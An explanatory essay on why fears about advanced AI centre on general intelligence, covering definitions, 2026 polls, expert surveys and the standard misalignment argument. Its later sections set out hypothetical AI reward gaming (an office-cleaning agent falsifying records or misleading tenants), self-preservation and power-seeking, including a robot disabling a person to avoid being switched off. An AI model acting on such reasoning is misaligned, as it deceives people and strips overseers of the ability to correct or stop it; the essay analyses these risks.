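# Why fears about advanced AI centre on artificial general intelligence

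## What separates a narrow tool from a general intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work that would require intelligence in a person, such as translating a sentence or choosing a chess move. Most such systems have been what researchers call narrow AI, which is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks and is useless outside them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, meaning mental rather than physical work. Researchers dispute exactly where the threshold lies.

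Much of the argument over whether AI endangers humanity depends on the difference between narrow and general systems, which is easiest to see in specific machines.

### From autocomplete to agents

The autocomplete on a phone keyboard takes in only the last few words the user typed and perhaps some record of the user's habits. All it can do is display a few suggested words above the keys. Its makers gave it one objective, to guess the next word, and when a guess is wrong, the user ignores it and keeps typing.

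A robot vacuum has more contact with the world. Its bumpers detect table legs, its downward-facing sensors detect the top of a staircase, and more expensive models map the room with a camera or laser. It can turn its wheels, spin its brushes and drive back to its charger without anyone steering. Its objective is to cover the floor, so it will sweep up flour that spills from a torn bag on a shelf but do nothing about the bag.

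A present-day AI agent usually consists of a large language model plus software that lets the model act. A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules) that developers first train to predict text, much as autocomplete does, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The agent senses whatever its software passes to the model, such as a written request, files, web pages, screenshots or the results of its own earlier steps. It can write and run code, click through websites, send messages and start other programs. Its objective is whatever the user asks for, so the same agent might be asked to repair a fault in a payroll program for one user and summarise forty contracts for another. The vacuum's objective was set at the factory, whereas users give the agent its objective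 with each request and don't have to choose from a fixed list.

The vacuum is also an agent under an older, looser definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collect seven definitions of "agent" from computer science. Under the earliest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. Several later definitions add planning, or goals that take many steps to reach. Usage is still not standard, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that people give the same label to a program that calls an outside tool and to a program that independently pursues a long objective. In arguments about AI risk, the word normally means a system that pursues a goal over many steps by observing, deciding and acting, often with software tools,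 and the vacuum fits that definition only on a generous reading.

### Generality, performance and autonomy

The agent differs from the vacuum in several ways that terms like "smarter" and "more advanced" don't distinguish. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that set out a scheme of "Levels of AGI", separates three properties.

Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target standard. Performance, or depth, is how well the system does a given task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For writing English, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The performance scale starts at "emerging", which is about level with an unskilled person or somewhat better. It then rises through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", which means better than every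 human. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out its own steps without human direction. It has a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone.

Autonomy differs from the other criteria because it depends partly on what a system's owners allow. A company could build an AGI and let it only answer questions, a case that Morris and colleagues raise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to settle claims about AGI, credits their scheme with stating explicitly that autonomy plays no part in deciding whether a system counts as general. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the opposite choice in its charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

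Five systems come out quite differently on the three properties.

| System | Generality | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic only | Superhuman | None; it responds to key presses |
| Chess engine | One game | Superhuman | Picks every move, but people start and stop the game |
| Self-driving car | Driving and navigation | High | High, on the roads it covers |
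| Early language model (ChatGPT, 2022–23) | A wide range of tasks in text | Near an unskilled person on most tasks, better on a few | Low; it answers when somebody writes to it |
| 2026 agent (GPT-6 Astra) | Wide, including unfamiliar settings | High but uneven | Long runs of steps alone, within the permissions its users grant |

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Musser argues that level of intelligence and generality are independent dimensions. The article's examples are calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Morris and colleagues put the calculator at the bottom of their table, under "No AI", but that is a judgement about whether it counts as AI, not about its skill at long division, which no human can match.

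A language model's breadth is not entirely independent of how well it is required to perform, because raising the standard reduces the range of tasks on which the model meets it. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Those models were general by the standard of an unskilled person but narrow by the standard of the median skilled adult, which they met in only a few subjects, and Morris and colleagues list them as both. A claim that a system is general is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the standard used.

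Autonomy is more clearly distinct from the other two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four real systems on scales from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go and is similar to a chess engine, scored 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. A Waymo self-driving car scored 4 and 2, and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 2 and 3. The car was the most autonomous of these three but less general than the chatbot, which acts only when someone types to it. Morris and colleagues expect that even a car able to drive itself everywhere, with skill at or above the 99th percentile, would still be narrow AI.

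Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade how much a system can change its surroundings, which is separate from how clever it is. AlphaGo scored 1 because it can only change the position on a simulated board. The car scored 4 because it moves among people and its actions may be impossible to reverse.

The fourth system they graded was an early agent that combined the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as control of a web browser. It matched ChatGPT-3.5 on generality and scored one level higher on autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once developers connect it to other software or give it a memory that lasts beyond one conversation.

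The agents of 2026 are hard to classify as narrow or general. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions, so they must work out both the goal and how to reach it. A calculator or chess engine could not attempt such a task. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness, the software that feeds a model tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Astra scored 99.9% with a different connection that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

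Either of the two figures could be called Astra's "performance". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that the same model then counts as more intelligent when it has a better harness. For assessing danger, the whole system seems the right thing to rate, because its actions depend on both the model and its tools.

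Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, so it needs both breadth and depth. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists, but Morris and colleagues still class it as narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" either mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious. The rough definition of AGI requires neither superintelligence nor consciousness. An AI could match ordinary people at cognitive tasks in general without outdoing the best of them, whether or not it is conscious.

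### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud was warning about war, mainly about what would happen if rival states could build weapons with self-copying molecular machinery, and described advanced artificial general intelligence as a second technology with much the same effect. The term referred to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. They need not be conscious, as long as they could fill almost any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle.

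Gubrud's reasoning already rested on generality. Gubrud argued that people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. Computers had taken over particular jobs without removing that limit, but a general replacement for the human brain would remove it, and a fully automated war machine could follow orders without delay or resistance. Gubrud saw the danger as coming chiefly from states arming against each other, but also mentioned the argument that machines would escape human control.

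Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also came up with the term "artificial general intelligence", without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001; the researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". Goertzel and fellow researcher Cassio Pennachin were then editing a book, with the working title "Real AI", on attempts to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the title too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI, and emailed friends for a better one. The editors chose Legg's suggestion, though it aroused little enthusiasm.

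The obvious alternative to "artificial general intelligence" was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used for roughly the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that it implied existing systems were "weak", which seemed insulting to the builders of systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played strong chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI", a term from John Searle, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General" had a useful association with the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel conceded that the word overstates things, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and proposed a formal definition that separated the generality of an intelligence from its degree.

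They wanted a separate name because mainstream AI research had turned to other goals. Goertzel and Pennachin's resulting book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), distinguished its subject from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. That aim was bad for a researcher's career. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, he said he had taken a doctorate in mathematics rather than join the narrow AI work then popular in computer science departments. When Goertzel and a colleague, Bruce Klein, held a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, they found that many AI researchers had been pursuing general intelligence quietly, for fear of what their peers would think. The name gave these researchers a shared label,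 which business leaders adopted only later.

### Existential risk and existential anxiety

Arguments that such systems are dangerous rely partly on the concept of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or very intelligent. Suppose a manufacturer trains a robot vacuum to avoid setting off its bumper, but the bumper covers only the front. A vacuum that learns to drive backwards into furniture meets the training objective perfectly but still damages the furniture.

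An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss could leave people alive, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A catastrophe that killed millions would not count if civilisation later recovered.

Existential anxiety is different from existential risk. The term comes from existentialist philosophy and psychology, and it means dread about death, meaning, or one's place in the world. A statement about existential risk is a claim about the world, and whether it is true does not depend on how anyone feels. A poll that finds many people worried about AI measures their worry, and it is evidence about the danger only to the extent that those people know something about it.

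Both kinds of concern appear in the same lists of harms. Morris and colleagues give example risks for each level of AI autonomy. For systems that lead the work while a person guides them, they list mass job loss, "societal-scale ennui" and a decline in the belief that humans are exceptional. For fully autonomous agents, they list misalignment and concentration of power. Societal ennui would be a real harm, but machines could cause it without threatening anyone's survival.

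## Who fears advanced AI, and is it general AI they fear?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Few pollsters mention general intelligence, so it is much less certain that respondents have it in mind. When people must choose, more pick harm by humans using AI than harm by AI acting alone. AI researchers also disagree, largely over whether advanced systems will have goals of their own.

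### The September 2026 polls

Several polling firms asked about AI in a month when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat). When asked to compare two threats, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

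The 33% are only the people who fear autonomous agents more, so the total who fear them is probably larger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models for harm, so many must hold both worries. YouGov polled 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

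The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, and asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Another 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% could not answer, according to Interfax's Russian report on the poll, *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*. *Politico* wrote that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That summary is accurate if it includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37% rated the risk above moderate.

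Poll results vary a lot with the question. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo in late October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, as Android Central reported. Seven months later, *The Argument*, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Concern is unlikely to have halved while AI was advancing quickly. The polls covered different populations, and some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean something short of extinction, so neither figure can be treated as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

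Jain also found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. These voters either don't connect the belief to politics or don't hold it very firmly.

### What the polls leave open about general AI

Quinnipiac asked about "future AI systems" and Public First about "advanced AI". A respondent could take either phrase to mean a superintelligence, a swarm of armed drones or a better chatbot. The Yahoo poll came closer to the definition of AGI by asking whether AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can, which 64% thought likely. In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control. These totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers, or whether they thought one would cause the other.

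The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked separately about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Most respondents saw the benefits as a good reason to develop such systems, and most saw the risks as a good reason not to. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards, but that condition makes it easier to agree. People who scored high on knowledge of AI were more likely to see the risks as a good reason not to go ahead. The score partly measured how accurately they judged AI's ability to deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so some correlation with worry was inevitable.

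Quinnipiac's choice between human misuse and autonomous agents gives some indication of whether people fear general AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two main routes by which AI might cause human extinction. One is accidents and misuse, such as a small group making a lethal pathogen with an AI system's help. The other is AI that pursues its own goals against human interests, which typically assumes AGI or superintelligence. If that is right, more Americans are worried about the route that doesn't need AGI. But the poll's options match these routes only loosely, because a government could misuse a fully general system, and a person who fears that would still have chosen "humans". The question is about who controls the AI, which is closer to autonomy than to generality.

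Worry about extinction has also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. A later poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. AI improved equally for both groups in those three years, so something besides the technology must explain the gap, and President Trump's dismissal of the warnings is an obvious candidate.

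### Researchers who expect a tool and researchers who expect an agent

AI researchers know more about the systems than the public does, but they disagree even more widely. Some put the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, known informally as "p(doom)", near zero, and others at 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning to find out why their views differ so much.

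Field turned common objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts into nine statements. Answers to several of the statements tended to fall into two clusters, which Field calls AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Agent |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | Neither |
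| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | Agent |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | Tool |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | Neither |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | Tool |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Tool |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | Neither |
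| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | Neither |

The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate them, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because people can overstate a risk that still deserves some researchers' time.

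The five statements in the clusters are about whether a system will have its own drives, whether people can switch it off and how seriously to take the result. None is about how many tasks the system can do. One respondent wrote that intelligence and autonomy are independent, and that current language models have broad understanding but no objectives. Someone with that view could expect AGI soon without fearing it.

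Field's definition of AGI makes the two statements that do mention AGI harder to interpret. Respondents read that AGI meant AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, possibly with other advanced capabilities. This definition sets a higher bar than matching ordinary people, and it hardly mentions breadth. Some of the 42% who thought AGI too distant to worry about might have answered differently about a machine as broadly competent as an office worker.

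The percentages can't safely be extended from the people who replied to AI experts in general. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field added around 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the study. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the 77%. Very few safety researchers replied. Their average scores are all exact sevenths, which suggests that there were seven of them, so comparisons between professions are weak evidence.

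Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Among all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Those who knew the idea better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23 (about 5% of the variation in answers). The causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Field's own experiment gives the unfamiliarity theory little support. Each respondent read one of four short passages, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story, and none clearly changed people's views. But with 87 people split among four passages, the experiment could have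 detected only a large effect.

A longer and livelier argument did change an audience's estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard book talk how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the fifteen who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience had chosen to attend. For comparison, AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on a similar question. An estimate that an hour's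 discussion can shift by 20 points is a rough impression, and there's no reason to think the public's answers to pollsters are any firmer.

### What studies of AI anxiety measure

Psychologists and doctors have also studied fear of AI as a mental health issue, and one of their studies reported far higher figures than any poll. For *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 adults in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They reported fear of death in 96% of participants, anxiety about meaninglessness in 92.7% and fear of condemnation in 93%, and warned of a possible "psychological pandemic".

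The questionnaire can't support that conclusion. It is a general scale of existential anxiety with thirteen yes-or-no items, such as "I never think about emptiness", none of which mentions AI. Alkhalifah and colleagues put the phrase "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of each item and changed nothing else. They describe one result as guilt over potential AI-related catastrophes, but the items behind it are only about feeling guilty.

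The study also had no comparison group. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers needed similar people to answer the same items without the added phrase. Existential worries are common anyway. Berman, Weems and Stickle (2006), in *Existential Anxiety in Adolescents*, gave the original scale to 139 pupils at a Florida high school, long before ChatGPT, and concluded that such worries may be normal at that age. The Saudi participants may have been more anxious than most people, but the study can't show that AI was the reason.

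The survey's own data suggest that AI was not causing the anxiety. Nearly half the participants, 143 of 300, did not know about recent AI developments such as ChatGPT. Their average anxiety score was 8.62 out of 13, against 8.65 for people who had used the chatbot. If AI had been causing the anxiety, those who didn't know about these developments should have been calmer. The headline rates are also higher than the rate for any single item behind them, so one anxious answer out of two or three was enough to count. And 82% answered "no" to "I know life has meaning", which raises doubts about how people understood an English questionnaire with an odd phrase added to the front.

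One result involves AI directly. People who strongly agreed that AI might soon take their job averaged 9.35 on the scale, and those who strongly disagreed averaged 5.85. This may be because anxious people agree more with worrying statements of every kind, and the fear is about employment, not general AI.

Psychiatrists do not treat AI anxiety as a diagnosis. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the research, describes it as a stress response that can worsen existing vulnerabilities and symptoms. Jo sorts it into five overlapping domains:

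- failing to keep up with the technology
- losing one's job or role
- distrust of systems that monitor people or make decisions nobody can explain
- unease about machines that seem human
- existential or catastrophic fear about the future

Only the last domain is about human survival. Narrow AI can provoke several of the others, since a program that rejects loan applications without giving reasons needs no general intelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a widely used questionnaire, has four dimensions, none of which is specifically about extinction. A high score is therefore weak evidence that someone fears AGI.

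Jo also asks clinicians to distinguish a patient's valid concerns from anxiety that is persistently out of proportion to the threat. A doctor can compare a fear of job loss or surveillance with the patient's circumstances. But researchers disagree so widely about the risk of extinction that there is no agreed level to compare that fear with.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

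Some critics object mainly that fear of advanced AI draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes and disputes that line. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called the extinction narrative a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy.

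Swoboda and colleagues set the objection out as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from real harms today. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that extinction talk caused the investment boom, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present problems, and that academics and civil-society figures, as well as executives, signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's colleagues on the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a side in this dispute,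 but the point about causation doesn't depend on his affiliation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the objection. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, or how much it would matter.

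The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

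Participants also rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms. Taken literally, this is strange, because extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps they didn't picture extinction when they read the question, or perhaps a ten-point scale doesn't go high enough to show the difference.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that more concern about extinction leaves ordinary readers with less concern for everything else. They are weaker evidence about lasting effects, because participants saw only a handful of headlines. Campaigners also have reason to doubt that extinction is the most effective message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the message was about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental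 health.

Much of the critics' case is about institutions, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Legislators have limited time and funders have limited money, so attention to one risk could displace another even if newspaper readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects political agendas, funding and regulation. Answering that would require evidence of what governments and funders would have done about present harms if nobody had been talking about extinction.

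## Why would a general system endanger humanity when a robot vacuum does not?

The usual argument that general AI is dangerous doesn't need machines that hate people or have feelings. It starts from a flawed objective, which a robot vacuum can also have, and adds claims about what a more capable system would do in pursuit of one. It has five premises:

1. People find it hard to specify a goal exactly, or to instil it in a system.
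2. A capable agent finds ways to meet its goal that nobody intended.
3. For many different goals, an agent does better with more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference.
4. Broad ability gives such an agent effective means, including planning, persuasion, programming and research.
5. People may then be unable to correct it.

The argument draws mainly on the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's version has six premises and adds, among other things, that by 2070 people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reproduces these premises, then disputes the reasoning behind them.

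Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance gets 33% for the whole argument, while someone who gives each 50% gets 3%. Moderate disagreement about each premise can therefore explain much of the spread in experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

### A vacuum with the wrong score

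Russell and Norvig (1995) warn in *Artificial Intelligence* that designers will often get what they ask for. If designers score a cleaning agent by how much dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In another version, from University of Minnesota course slides, the vacuum sucks up dirt, dumps it back on the floor and sucks it up again.

The textbook's imaginary vacuum works in a world of two squares. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the book, lists its possible actions as moving left, moving right, sucking and doing nothing. None of these puts dirt back on the floor, so the vacuum can't exploit the flawed score. If each square starts with one unit of dirt, it can collect only two units. If it could also dump dirt, it could collect 50 units in 100 steps by alternating between sucking and dumping.

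The damage is still small. The vacuum is on one of two squares, each either clean or dirty, so its world has eight possible arrangements, and the worst outcome is a dirty floor. A real vacuum with this fault would waste electricity and wear out the carpet until its owner noticed and picked it up.

Suppose a property company puts an AI agent in charge of cleaning an office block and scores it by the kilograms of dirt it collects. The agent can write code, spend money from a company account and send messages. To raise its score, it could alter the weighing records, buy topsoil to count as dirt, or tell tenants that doormats are a fire hazard so that they remove them and more dirt gets in. The score has the same flaw as the vacuum's, but the agent has far more ways to exploit it, and most of them affect things beyond the floor, such as the company's money and its tenants.

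### Goals that leave something out

Russell and Norvig would instead measure how clean the floor is, which they admit is harder than weighing the dirt. In the Minnesota slides' version, the vacuum loses 50 points for each dirty room and one point for each move. That score is probably good enough for a device that can affect only two rooms. A complete score for the office agent would also have to cover the company's accounts, the tenants' safety, honesty towards suppliers and much else that nobody would think to write down.

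Even when designers reward the right thing, a system can learn a different goal. Thorstad gives examples from simple systems of both a badly chosen reward and a wrongly learned goal. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was given the right reward in a game where it opened chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them always helped, and the agent learned to collect keys as a goal in itself. When it reached a setting with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

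*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, bases much of its argument on this second problem. Engineers adjust a neural network's numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the drives this produces will match the intended ones only loosely. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply none.

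Thorstad accepts that errors of both kinds will happen but doubts that they will be large enough to endanger humanity. Russell's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then proposed this plan. It refused on the ground that the point of a cure is to save lives. A system that has learned from most of human writing does not need to be told this.

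That is a good reply to the picture of a literal-minded genie but a weaker one to the worry about training, because a model can recognise a bad plan in conversation and still have learned to take harmful steps when they score well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites an experiment with language models playing text games. The models that researchers had trained further to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions, though they presumably understood as much about morality as the others.

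How much harm an error does also depends on its type. Thorstad's example of a slight misalignment is a system that values green tea a little too much, and it's hard to see how that could ruin anything. The vacuum's score, by contrast, leaves out clean floors entirely. Russell compares such omissions to externalities in economics, which are harms, such as pollution, that fall outside a company's accounts and so don't restrain it. Thorstad's optimism is reasonable if training tends to produce goals with slightly wrong weights, but if it tends to produce goals that give something important no weight at all, more ability makes matters worse.

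### Plans outside the designers' list

Omohundro (2009) claimed in *AGI-08 Talk*, a short talk given in 2008, that even a chess robot could be dangerous. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, much like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Dutch university research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, replies that this is impossible by definition. A chess program looks for good moves within a space of legal positions that its programmers defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power lets it search the space more deeply, but it will never find the plan "bribe the opponent", because no sequence of legal moves amounts to a bribe.

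The reply is right about chess programs and about the two-square vacuum, which couldn't dump its dirt until someone added that action. But Omohundro was describing a robot that can reason about its own hardware and the people around it. Nobody has listed the office agent's permitted moves. It can run any program it can write and send any message it can compose, so its designers can't check every possible step in advance, as they could with the vacuum's eight possible states. A mediocre assistant with an email account has a wider range of possible plans than the best chess engine, so generality matters here before intelligence does.

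The danger comes from combining a wide range of plans with a goal under which some harmful plans score highly. A wide range doesn't by itself make an agent choose a bad plan. Broad knowledge also helps an agent work out what its users meant, and if its goal is to do what they meant, it will use that knowledge to avoid the topsoil plan.

### Survival and resources as means to an end

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out the most familiar objection in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence is the ability to apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal and doesn't supply the goal. Humans seek dominance because they evolved as social primates, for whom dominance was an advantage. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females don't compete for dominance. AI never went through natural selection,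 so it has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes Steven Pinker making a similar point, that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

The reply is instrumental convergence, which is compatible with most of what LeCun and Zador say. Omohundro argued that a chess robot needs no survival instinct to try to stay on, because staying on is a means to the goal its makers gave it, and it can't play chess once it is switched off. Computing power, money and raw materials are also means to almost any goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the five aims on which Bostrom expected very different agents to converge: self-preservation, keeping their present goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, better technology and more resources. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but he wrote in the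 abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that they appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so careful designers might be able to prevent them.

Russell made the point with a simple example in a 2019 public exchange with LeCun, Zador and others, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee has a value of 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above zero, even for a robot without hatred or ambition.

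Zador and LeCun each objected that the example leaves something out. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because other people retaliate. LeCun said that only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards, such as a penalty for harming anyone. If *q* is the chance that retaliation stops the robot and *c* is the penalty, pressing the button yields 1 − *q* − *c*, so it is worthwhile only if *q* + *c* is smaller than *p*. If the penalty exceeds the value of the coffee, the robot never presses the button.

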